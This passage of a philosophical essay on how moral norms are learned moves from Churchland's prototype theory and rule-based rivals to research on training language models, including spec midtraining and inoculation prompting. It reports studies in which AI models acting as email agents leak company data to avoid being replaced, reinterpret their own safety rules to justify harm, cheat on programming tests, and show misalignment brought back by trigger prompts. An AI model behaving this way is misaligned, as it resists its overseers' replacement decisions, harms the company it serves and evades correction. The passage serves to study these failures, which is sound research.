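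The girl may be wrong about Johnny, who may have been taking back a banana that Michael stole from him earlier. Churchland would say that she matched the scene to the wrong prototype, and that she may suddenly match it to a different one if she learns more. If so, her verdict was mistaken because the banana belonged to Johnny, and ownership is itself a matter of norms. The scene may have fit her prototype of theft as closely as any real theft would. Churchland's account explains how she came to see a theft, but it relies on a standard from outside the account to count her as wrong.

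Churchland thinks people who disagree about a moral question have usually matched the same case to different prototypes. In the abortion debate, one side sees an early fetus as a cluster of cells without a mind, and the other sees a defenceless person. The first side points out its similarities to an acorn and the second its similarities to a newborn baby, and he thinks quoting rules rarely settles the matter. The same conflict can occur within one person, who may hesitate between sparing a friend's feelings and being honest with her.

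This account describes much moral argument well. However, Churchland also says that both sides of the abortion debate usually agree that the central question is whether the fetus is a person. That question is central only because both sides accept that killing an innocent person is wrong, so they seem to share a rule and disagree about whether it applies.

### A map of broken promises

Two dimensions are enough to show how a prototype differs from a stated rule. Suppose a learner scores every broken promise from 0 to 10 for the harm it did, and from 0 to 10 for how good the reason was. A teacher presents four breaches as wrong, with scores of (6,1), (8,1), (6,3) and (8,3), and four as excusable, with scores of (2,7), (4,7), (2,9) and (4,9). The learner averages each group. Its prototype of a wrong breach is (7,2) and its prototype of an excusable one is (3,8), although it has never met a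 case with either pair of scores. It classifies each new case by the nearer prototype. The boundary between the verdicts is the line of points that are equally far from both:

reason = (2 × harm + 5) / 3

A breach that did 2 points of harm therefore needs a reason worth more than 3, while one that did 8 points needs a reason worth more than 7. A parent might instead state a simple rule that a breach is excusable if the reason scores at least 5.

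Suppose the teacher adds a ninth lesson, that a breach with scores of (7,7) was wrong. Before this lesson, the learner would have excused that breach. The lesson moves the prototype of a wrong breach from (7,2) to (7,3), which is just enough for the learner to judge it wrong.

| New case (harm, reason) | Parent's rule | Prototypes after eight lessons | Prototypes after nine lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
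| (2,4) | wrong | excusable | excusable |
| (9,6) | excusable | wrong | wrong |
| (6,6) | excusable | excusable | wrong |

The ninth lesson also changed the verdict on (6,6), a case the teacher never mentioned. The parent's rule stays the same until someone amends it.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the formula for the boundary is also a rule that anyone could write down and follow. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the rule would be too long to use in practice, but it would still match the learner's verdicts. The learner differs from someone following the rule because it reaches its verdicts without stating the rule, and because any new lesson can move the boundary.

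### The case against rules

Churchland argues against the idea that people behave morally by applying a set of rules stored in their heads. He holds that rules, in the literal sense, require language, and points out that chimpanzees, wolves and lions maintain a complex social order without it. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and may return the food.

Churchland also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost her language after a stroke but could still drive, cook dinner, comfort a crying child and share out pastries fairly. He also cites a congressman who defended a courthouse display of the Ten Commandments on the grounds that they are the foundation of morality, but who could name only three when asked on television. Churchland presumes the man is decent anyway, and concludes that his decency doesn't come from a list in his memory.

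Speed is another difficulty for rules. A basketball player who had memorised 10,000 of them could not find the right one in time. A chess program that considers 30 possible moves at each point has to examine 810,000 sequences to look two full turns ahead. Computers can do this, but a neuron completes at most about a hundred cycles a second, so the brain must do many things at once instead of working through a list. Churchland had also argued in 1998 that moral character takes decades to develop, so nobody can acquire it by embracing a set of rules in a moment of conversion.

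These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Aunt Betty learned to be fair while she still had language, so her case doesn't show that she could have learned it without words. Nobody can write down how to play chess like a grandmaster, but the rules about which moves are legal fit on a page, and every competent player knows them. Moral wisdom may be like playing well, while "don't steal" may be more like the rule for moving a knight.

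Rules may not need language either. In *All the Monkeys Aren't in the Zoo*, Michael Stingl borrows a definition of a rule from David Braybrooke and two colleagues, as an intentional blocking operation. A parent imposes a rule by putting out an arm whenever a toddler heads for the road, but not by happening to have parked a car in the way. Stingl suggests that young chimpanzees who persistently tease their elders are finding out how far they can go, and so forming a representation of the group's rules. The primatologist Frans de Waal is less sure that these are real rules, because chimpanzees enforce them but apparently don't teach them.

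In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), Churchland argues more persuasively that rules are useless to anyone who can't already recognise the things they mention. A rule against stealing, for example, would not help a child who couldn't tell stealing from borrowing. This resembles Brandom's argument that applying a rule can't always require another rule. Churchland's argument shows that rules are not enough for moral knowledge, but not that they are unnecessary.

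### What words add

The philosopher Andy Clark accepts most of Churchland's picture of the brain but thinks it neglects public language. In *Word and Action* (2000), he argues that moral reasoning is largely collaborative. Groups with different needs have to find a policy that all of them can accept, for example on euthanasia or what the law should allow online. They can't exchange synaptic weights, so they put their needs into words, often crudely, and trade proposals until they reach a compromise. Brief maxims are therefore useful to experts as well as beginners.

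Clark also thinks that words change what an individual can learn. Learning procedures tend to find surface patterns in their examples and miss deeper relations. But if someone labels the poker hands 9-10-J-Q-K and 10-J-Q-K-A "straight", the pattern the hands share becomes as easy to detect as a shared colour. According to Clark, "promise", "duty" and "right" are labels of this kind, which societies have accumulated through long trial and error.

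Such a label can help the simplest promise network, which could not learn to condemn both breaking a promise without a release and insisting on keeping one after a release. Suppose the teacher calls both of these "disregard", and the network gets a third input that is 1 whenever this word applies. A weight of 1 on the new input and 0 on the other two now solves the problem. The network only has to copy the new input, but it depends on someone to supply it. A network with hidden units could learn this pattern without the label, so the argument concerns harder patterns.

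Clark's evidence comes from chimpanzees studied by Roger Thompson and colleagues. Some of the animals had learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects. These chimpanzees could judge that a pair of cups and a pair of shoes show the same relation. Chimpanzees without this training could not learn to do so. Clark conjectures that the successful animals recalled a token for each pair and compared the tokens. But tokens may not be essential, since Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported in 2015 that crows trained only to match items could also match relations.

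Churchland accepts much of this in his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition*, where he calls Clark's essay "a step forward from which there should be no retreat". He agrees that language and public rules let people accumulate practical wisdom over many lifetimes, discuss how to apply it, and identify violations consistently. He adds that banks, universities and supreme courts could not exist without the rules that govern them.

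Churchland still denies that rules are the inner causes of moral behaviour. He regards them as external aids, like diagrams and written sums. Adding large numbers is easier on paper than in one's head, and he thinks moral argument and laws help people in a similar way. He says people typically turn to them only when their dealings with one another have gone wrong.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means he has to give up the claim that moral knowledge is only a configuration of synaptic weights. If part of what a society knows about fair trials is kept in its laws, examining its members' brains would not reveal all of it. People can also check their prototypes against public rules. A judge may give up her first impression of a case when she finds that it conflicts with a statute. The learner with the map of broken promises has no such rule to consult and can correct the map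 only through further lessons.

### Networks that judged moral cases

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, tested how well a network could classify moral cases without stated principles. His small recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one step to the next, received descriptions of one person killing another or letting the other die, with details such as a motive of self-defence or money. Guarini supplied verdicts for the training cases, and the networks learned to classify cases as permissible or impermissible. In 2006 he concluded that such networks might do a significant amount of classification, but that reclassifying cases was harder.

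People often reclassify a case after comparing it with another. Someone who condemns one act but permits a similar one looks for a relevant difference between them, and if she finds none, she changes one of her verdicts. Guarini's networks could not do this alone, because they had no way to represent the reasons for their classifications, either internally or to others.

Guarini also used his networks to question the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles and that a feature counting against one act may count in favour of another. Dancy had suggested that neural networks could help explain how moral judgement works without principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini raises doubts about this and gives a role to contributory standards, which are principles about what counts for or against an act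 but doesn't settle the verdict alone.

The map of broken promises contains standards of this kind. After the first eight lessons, choosing the nearer prototype is equivalent to multiplying the reason score by 12, subtracting 8 times the harm score, and excusing the breach if the result is above 20. The learner therefore conforms to two general principles that nobody stated to it, that more harm always counts against a breach and that a better reason always counts in its favour. This shows that learning from cases alone is no evidence for particularism, but it doesn't refute Dancy, since a network with hidden units can make the effect of one feature depend on others.

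In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tried moral classification on a far larger scale. They built their system, Delphi, by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of text and training it further on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations. People who checked its answers to new questions accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model without this training. Delphi's answers also varied with context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong.

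Users soon found that Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy, and that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. The genocide answer suggests that adding a pleasant phrase could push Delphi towards approving any act. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project because it turned a collection of people's opinions into verdicts about right and wrong. Delphi's accuracy measured how well it matched one group's judgements, so a system could score perfectly while repeating the prejudices behind them.

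Both projects are now mainly of historical interest. Developers no longer need a separate moral classifier, because general-purpose language models can discuss moral questions, compare cases and offer reasons. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from one such model, GPT-4o, slightly higher than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's newspaper column. More capable models have since replaced GPT-4o. Language models have overcome some practical limits of Guarini's networks, but good ratings for their advice don't show that they learn morality as people do.

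### Learning a rule from a few scoldings

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher at Cornell University, thinks that people acquire many moral rules by rational inference from a few examples. Suppose a girl hears adults scold three people, each for breaking his own promise. She considers a narrow rule, which forbids people to break their own promises, and a wide rule, which also forbids them to let others break theirs.

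Suppose that half of all scoldings under the wide rule would be for letting someone else break a promise. The chance that all three would be for the person's own broken promise is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Under the narrow rule, this result is certain. If the girl started with no preference between the rules, Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives the narrow rule a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. After only one scolding, it would have been about 67%.

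The delta rule has no comparable effect because, as with network D, it never changes the weight on an input that no lesson includes. A network trained only to judge the cases in its lessons can't learn from what nobody gets scolded for, as the girl can. A network trained to predict the next scolding could, so the difference depends on what the network is trained to do.

In 2016, Nichols and colleagues reported that adults could infer a narrow rule from a single violation. After learning that someone had broken the rule by intentionally causing an outcome, participants inferred that it prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it to happen.

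Such a strong preference might be innate, but Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols proposed in 2017 that people learn it. They suggested that because most of the rules people know are about what they do, not what they allow, people expect a new rule to be about what they do as well. To test this, Ayars and Nichols taught one group three rules against producing an outcome and another group three rules against allowing one. When both groups then had to work out a new rule, those who had learned the rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing one. In a second study, learning three such rules had a greater effect than learning one.

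These results show that people can learn what kind of rule to expect, as well as particular rules. But the participants were adults who already knew many rules, so the results don't show that children first acquire the preference this way.

### An inborn grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, thinks that children couldn't learn as much about morality as they do without inborn moral principles. He models his argument on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language from scratch.

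In Mikhail's account, the mind first works out the structure of an action, including what the agent did, what she was trying to achieve, and whether any harm was a means to her goal or only a side effect. It then applies unconscious rules. One forbids intentional battery, which is harmful contact without consent. Another is a version of the principle of double effect, which may permit harm as a side effect of achieving a greater good, but not as a means to it.

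Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues tested such judgements in about 5,000 people over the internet and published the results in 2007. Of these, 85% thought it permissible to divert a runaway train from five people towards one, but only 12% thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to stop it. In two further cases, which were much more alike, someone could divert the train onto a side track that looped back towards the five. When a heavy man on the loop would stop the train, 56% thought diverting it permissible. When a heavy object would stop the train but a man was standing in front of the object, 72% did.

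Both of these choices involve a switch, kill one person and save five. A map that showed only the numbers of people killed and saved would put them at the same point. Mikhail can distinguish them because the man's death is part of the means in one case and a side effect in the other. Many participants could not adequately justify treating such pairs differently, which fits the idea that they were using a rule they couldn't state.

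Churchland's arguments against rules don't apply to this account, because someone who has lost her language, or can name only three of the commandments, could still have unconscious rules. A prototype theorist can also explain the loop cases by adding a dimension for whether the victim is used as a means. The dispute is then about whether that dimension is inborn, as Mikhail thinks, or produced by experience, as Churchland would expect.

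### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Learning from one example is a problem for gradual weight adjustment only if the network starts untrained. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths reported training a network on many artificial languages, chosen to give it the expectations of a Bayesian learner. The network could then learn a new language from relatively few examples. Gradual adjustments might similarly prepare a person's brain to infer a rule from one scolding. Nichols could then be right about what learners infer, and Churchland about how their brains infer it.

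Agreement across cultures doesn't settle the question either. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) put three trolley dilemmas to 70,000 people in 42 countries and found the same order of acceptability for the sacrifices in every country. This is some evidence for a common structure, though similar experiences of causing harm might also explain it. But Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared ten societies and found large differences in how much an agent's intentions affected moral judgements. Mikhail could reply that experience adjusts an inborn grammar, as in Chomsky's theory of language, but he would then have to say in advance which differences such a grammar can't produce.

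A better test would teach people unfamiliar rules and control which examples they saw. If they learn by moving prototypes, a correction should change their verdicts on similar cases, as the ninth lesson did for (6,6), even when no simple rule links the cases. If they infer rules, they should extend a correction to cases that look quite different but fall under the same rule, and become more confident in a narrow rule as they see more examples that all fit it. If they have an inborn grammar, some rules, such as one that permits harm as a means but forbids it as a side effect, should be hard to learn however good the evidence is.

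Researchers could give the same lessons to artificial networks, whose entire training histories they can control. If a network learned to distinguish means from side effects without labels for them, that would weaken Mikhail's claim that the distinction must be inborn. But it would not show that children learn the distinction, especially if the network needed far more examples than a child hears.

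### From classifying to caring

Having values takes more than classifying actions correctly. A patient known as EVR had been a respected accountant and a faithful husband until surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His IQ remained 140, but within six months he had lost his job for irresponsibility, made a series of damaging financial decisions, and got divorced. He could still reason normally about social and moral problems in tests, as Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported in 1991, but his reasoning no longer guided his life as it had before.

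Churchland attributes this to broken connections between EVR's practical reasoning and the emotional reactions that normally accompany it. His account can allow for such cases because he thinks moral knowledge includes skills of action as well as perception. On this view, to acquire a value, a child must gradually learn to see a situation as a betrayal, for example, and to feel and act accordingly.

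Even so, skill alone doesn't explain what makes a value moral. Churchland says that a child must learn, among other things, to win and keep people's trust. A successful fraudster does both very well. He may recognise a betrayal as readily as his victims do and not mind committing one. Churchland could reply that the fraudster has different prototypes, because he sees a trusting stranger as an opportunity. That may be true, but he plausibly sees the stranger that way because he wants the stranger's money. An account of how people acquire values must therefore also explain what they come to want.

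Clark's account of labels has a similar gap. The word "promise" can help a child notice what a breach and a betrayal have in common, but a fraudster also knows the word and still deceives people.

On Nichols's account, a person who infers a rule would also need some motive to obey it. One possible motive is a general tendency to follow rules. In an experiment by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016), participants guided a figure past a series of traffic lights. Many waited for green, as instructed, although waiting cost them money and nobody punished them for going through on red. A tendency to follow rules could explain why a newly learned rule affects behaviour at once, but someone who keeps a promise only because there is a rule doesn't yet care about the person she promised. In earlier work, Nichols argued that emotional responses to suffering give rules against harm their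 special importance.

Mikhail's grammar is a theory of how people judge, not of why they act on their judgements. A person could apply the principle of double effect perfectly and not care about the resulting judgement. To explain why people act on their judgements, a theory of inborn grammar would therefore need to add a source of concern, which might be inborn or learned.

Stingl thinks that sympathy provides concern for others, and that it is older than moral argument. De Waal distinguishes empathy, which is understanding another's distress by feeling it, from sympathy, which is caring enough to want to relieve it. Stingl draws on Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson's argument that natural selection may have favoured parents who care directly about their children over parents who help them only for the good feeling it gives. What is good for a child often doesn't feel good to the parent,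 so the good feeling would be a less reliable motive.

If he is right, moral training can build on sympathy that children already have and doesn't have to create concern for others through corrections. When a child breaks a promise and her parent asks her to look at her friend's disappointed face, the parent is connecting that sympathy to broken promises. Delphi had no sympathy for its training to build on. The training adjusted Delphi's verdicts to match people's judgements, but Delphi had no promises of its own to keep, and its verdicts never had to compete with other goals.

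## Language models trained on the same examples with different stated reasons

Researchers have begun to compare language models trained to behave the same way but given different reasons or instructions for that behaviour. A similar comparison can be made with a child. A parent who stops her son from breaking a promise might tell him that his friend is counting on him, or that people will stop trusting him. He keeps the promise either way, but the two reasons give him different guidance the next time, if his friend is counting on him and nobody else would ever find out.

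### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Developers of language models often write a model spec, or constitution, that describes how a model should behave. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. These conversations often fit several principles, just as the lessons for networks A and B fitted more than one rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, therefore added a stage before fine-tuning. In this stage, the model learns to predict the text of many artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

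The researchers' simplest experiment used fine-tuning conversations in which an assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because she likes affordable things, likes American things, or just likes how those cheeses taste. The researchers wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on support for America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each on documents about one of the specs. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

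The two copies behaved differently in areas the conversations had not covered. In art, transport and fashion, the affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items. The other copy gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. As a control, the researchers trained more copies on the documents and general instruction-following, but left out the cheese conversations. These copies showed their spec's value less strongly, so the documents alone don't explain the result. Training on cheese strengthened whichever value the documents had connected with it. The researchers repeated the training four times with different random seeds.

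Because of the documents, the two copies of Llama had different weights when they began training on the same examples, as networks A and B did. But the starting weights of A and B were arbitrary, whereas anyone who had read the two specs could have predicted how each copy of Llama would generalize from the examples.

### Rules with and without explanations

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, for example by leaking company data. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations, very different from the tests.

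| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning came close to this result alone. With the documents, a comparable result also took 10 to 60 times fewer examples. However, with enough examples of written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. At least in this test, an explanation could have much the same effect as many extra examples.

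The researchers also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only those rules, one added the values behind them, and one added enough subrules to match the length of the spec with the values. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, so some of the benefit of explaining a rule may come from the added detail.

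Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The rate of policy misuse for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 was 20% and 6% with the bare rules, 12% and 2% with subrules, and 2% and 0% with explanations. This fits Brandom's argument that further rules can't guarantee that a rule is applied correctly. But a model could misapply an explanation too, and these results show only that misuse was less frequent with explanations.

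### An instruction that limits what a model learns

Researchers can also pair each example with an instruction to produce the behaviour it shows. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to a set of maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers normally learns both habits. The researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and removed it after training. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

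They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training two copies on the same capitalised Spanish answers, and then asked each copy to be concise. The copy trained with the Spanish instruction gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English, and the copy trained with the capitals instruction gave 96% in ordinary Spanish. Nevan Wichers and colleagues independently developed the same technique, with support from the fellows programme of the AI company Anthropic, and used it on models that learn to cheat on programming tests.

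The technique matters more for emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the same training examples. The models still learned to write insecure code, but when tested without the instruction, they rarely misbehaved on other subjects. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong instruction of this kind reduced misaligned answers in three models from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

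Betley and colleagues had also tried giving an innocent reason for the insecure code. In one dataset, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The assistant's code was the same as before, but models trained on this dataset didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the request could explain the assistant's behaviour without assuming that it meant harm.

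Tan and colleagues think an inoculating instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. A small network shows how this could happen. Its first input is 1 for every question, and its second is 1 only when the instruction is present. The output measures how strongly the network shows the trait, and the target in every lesson is 1. The delta rule changes the weights on all active inputs by the same amount.

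| Instruction during training | Starting weights | Final weights | Later output without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Irrelevant to the trait | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Already produces most of the trait | (0, 0.9) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.05 |

In the last row, the error starts at only 0.1, so the first weight hardly changes and the network barely shows the trait on ordinary questions. But even an irrelevant instruction halves the later output, because it is present in every lesson and the network comes to depend on it for half of the trait.

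### Irrelevant instructions and single words

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports a similar effect in language models. Some of the training instructions, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise," had nothing to do with the trait. One of these irrelevant instructions substantially reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant instructions didn't suppress either habit.

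Varying the wording of the instruction helps to separate the two effects. Suppose the small network is trained equally often on nine wordings of an irrelevant instruction, each with its own input. The later output is then 0.9 instead of 0.5, because no single wording is present often enough to account for much of the trait. For an instruction that already produces most of the trait, using nine wordings raises the later output only from 0.05 to 0.09. So if inoculation works by making the trait unsurprising, it should still work when the wording varies.

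When Riché and Warncke varied the wording, inoculation no longer reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, and it lost most of its effect on misalignment from examples of cheating. They concluded that a fixed pattern in the training data can explain at least part of the published results, though they couldn't say how much. They trained only one model for each condition.

The meaning of the instruction makes some difference. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction describing the assistant's habit of putting subtle errors in code prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar instruction that left out the errors did not. The effect also depended on wording that seems irrelevant to any reason. Instructions containing the word "malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

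In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on those lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 25% of the time, up from 10% before fine-tuning. Including an instruction to hate owls during fine-tuning prevented the increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. Hating owls is an unlikely reason to produce an owl lover's numbers. The researchers suggest that the presence of the word "owl" in the instruction prevented the increase.

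Earlier training can also give an instruction its effect. Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." That instruction then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. They also taught it to use capitals when told "You are Alice", but this instruction was less effective as an inoculation against capitals.

### How the trait returns

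Inoculation doesn't remove the trait. In the last row of the table, the small network's output is still 1 when the instruction is present. If another prompt activates the second input at half strength, the output is 0.525. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of difference in versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad advice. On average, these models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction and 48.1% of the time with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Some of this increase may just be obedience, since the models were told to be malicious.

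Obedience can't explain a result in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Models trained on insecure code with the same inoculating instruction gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The original model and models trained on secure code didn't. Giving an innocent reason for the insecure code had a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on examples with that reason gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when a question came with a note that it was for a class. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

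The same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The resulting models identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used this format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of them identified themselves as Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Several models also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters." A different inoculating instruction had fewer such effects, so giving a model the opposite of its training instruction doesn't always bring back the trait.

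A model can learn to behave differently in a particular context even when nobody states a reason. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip, but to none from someone bored on a road trip.

To investigate why some prompts bring a trait back and others don't, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activity just before it answered each prompt with its activity during the inoculated training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment a prompt produced, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. For capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These are only correlations, but they suggest that how the model represents a prompt matters more than the prompt's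 wording.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction. Afterwards, the original instruction still produced misalignment in about 12% of answers, but a harmless variant and the opposite instruction produced none. After training on another model's wrong answers, the original instruction produced misalignment in about 22% of answers. Training on written-out reasoning also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

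Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues propose another remedy in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). They add the inoculating instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait, and pair examples of good behaviour with neutral, unrelated or negated instructions. These pairings teach the model which prompts should not produce the trait. But learning not to show a trait isn't always enough. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim and give the right answer.

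### A reason supplied in advance

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined the two methods. They invented a name for a special mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave in this mode for research purposes but behave normally outside it. They then told the model it was in this mode and trained it to give risky advice. Outside the mode, the model gave misaligned responses in 21% of tests on similar questions and 17% of other tests. A model trained with the same instructions but without the documents gave them in 49% and 41%, respectively.

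Some of this effect didn't depend on a reason for misbehaving. In other documents, the mode only made AI systems talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or it changed nothing. On average, these documents still lowered the rates by about 9 and 13 percentage points, compared with about 32 and 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", an ordinary phrase that resembled the invented name, raised the rates to 51% and 37%. Using six times as many documents gave worse results.

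They suggest that this may have happened because of an effect that Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation Neglect*. Models fine-tuned on documents that mark a claim as false come to treat it as true, and conversations marked as malicious can teach them the malicious behaviour. Mayne and colleagues also found that models can learn to take the warning into account, but that further training easily undoes this. A parent who tells her son about a broken promise to condemn it expects him to remember that it was wrong. But a language model is trained to predict both the warning and the bad example, and the example may have more influence.

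### Rationale or association

Li and colleagues want models to do "the right thing for the right reasons", and their results may suggest that a model learns a norm together with its rationale. On this reading, the two copies of Llama learned different norms from the same cheese conversations because they had learned different reasons for them. This would mean that examples alone do not determine what a model learns.

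On the other reading, the documents and instructions are just more training history and work by statistical association. Under the delta rule, what a network learns about one input carries over to inputs that overlap with it, and something similar may have happened in Llama. If the documents made its internal representations of cream cheese and inexpensive paintings more alike, training it to prefer one could also have made it prefer the other. This reading fits Turner's view because it explains the difference between the two copies entirely by their training histories.

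On both readings, examples alone don't determine what a model learns, as networks A and B showed. The readings differ on whether affordability is the model's reason, meaning that the model prefers cream cheese because it is affordable and would choose differently if it weren't.

For inoculation, the evidence favours association. If a model had learned to call itself Hitler for the reason that it was instructed to adopt an unexpected character, it should have stopped when told never to adopt one. It is also hard to see how an instruction to hate owls could be a reason for producing an owl lover's numbers. The best evidence against association is that the instruction about errors in code prevented misalignment, while the nearly identical one did not. This shows that an instruction's content matters, but it could do so through its associations.

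The evidence from the specs is more evenly balanced between a learned rationale and a learned association. A model that had learned a rationale should generalize from cheese to art, but a strong enough association could produce the same result. The low rate of policy misuse is more suggestive of a rationale, because a model that understands a rule's purpose should be harder to persuade to misapply it. But training on many explanations might also make a model less likely to produce excuses for misapplying a rule, even if it didn't understand the explanations.

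### Taking away the reason

A better test would keep the cheeses the same and change the facts that are supposed to justify the preference. Researchers could tell both copies of Llama that Brie is now cheaper than cream cheese. In a separate test, they could tell both copies that the cream cheese is French and the Brie is from Wisconsin. If each copy had learned its rationale, the two should choose as follows.

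| New information | Affordability copy | America copy |
|---|---|---|
| Brie is cheaper | Brie | Cream cheese |
| The Brie is American and the cream cheese is French | Cream cheese | Brie |

If the copies had only learned to associate cream cheese with a favoured value, they might choose it in all four cases. A third copy, trained on the cheese conversations but not the documents, would show how often a model changes its answer just because someone mentions a price. The researchers should also avoid words like "affordable", which might influence the choice by association. They could instead give the prices and weights of two packs and let the model work out which costs less per gram.

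Another test would change the documents instead of the facts. One set could say that people prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, and another that they prefer it even though it is affordable, with the same words appearing about equally often. If both sets made a model favour cheap paintings, the stated reason would have made little difference. Researchers could also suppress the model's internal representation of price and see whether its preference for cream cheese disappeared. Kwon and colleagues call for similar causal experiments on the return of inoculated traits.

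A model that failed the price test could still have learned the rationale, since people also keep habits after the reasons for them have gone. Passing the test would be good evidence that the model's choices depend on affordability, as a person's might. Someone who prefers the second reading could still say that the model had learned a more complicated association, between a cheese being cheaper and choosing it. But if this association led the model to revise its choices in all the right cases, there might be no experiment that could distinguish the two readings.

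These results don't show whether affordability is a good reason for choosing a painting, or whether anyone ought to choose by it. Li and colleagues chose two values to show that the same conversations could teach either. A spec that based the preferences on contempt for the French would probably also have worked, and a model trained on it might pass every test of having learned that rationale. Similarly, when the email agent leaks less data after training, the researchers count this as an improvement because they already think it should not leak any.

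## Whether an origin in training weakens a norm's authority

People also judge changes in one another by standards they already hold. Suppose a girl grows up in a slaveholding family in the American South. Her parents praise her for giving orders firmly and scold her for eating with the enslaved children, and by twelve she thinks slavery is proper. They also teach her that it is cruel to take a child from its mother. At twenty she watches an auctioneer sell a mother to one buyer and her son to another. She can't reconcile the sale with what her parents taught her about cruelty, and within a few years she condemns slavery.

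Her brother has nearly the same upbringing but changes in the opposite direction. The auctions trouble him as a boy, but he takes over the estate, gets used to them and loses his doubts. A complete record of both lives, down to the strength of every connection in their brains, would explain why she condemns slavery and he approves of it, but it would not show which of them had improved. Nearly everyone now thinks she did, but her training supplied both the old verdict and the lesson she used to criticise it, so it is not obvious what standard makes her change an improvement.

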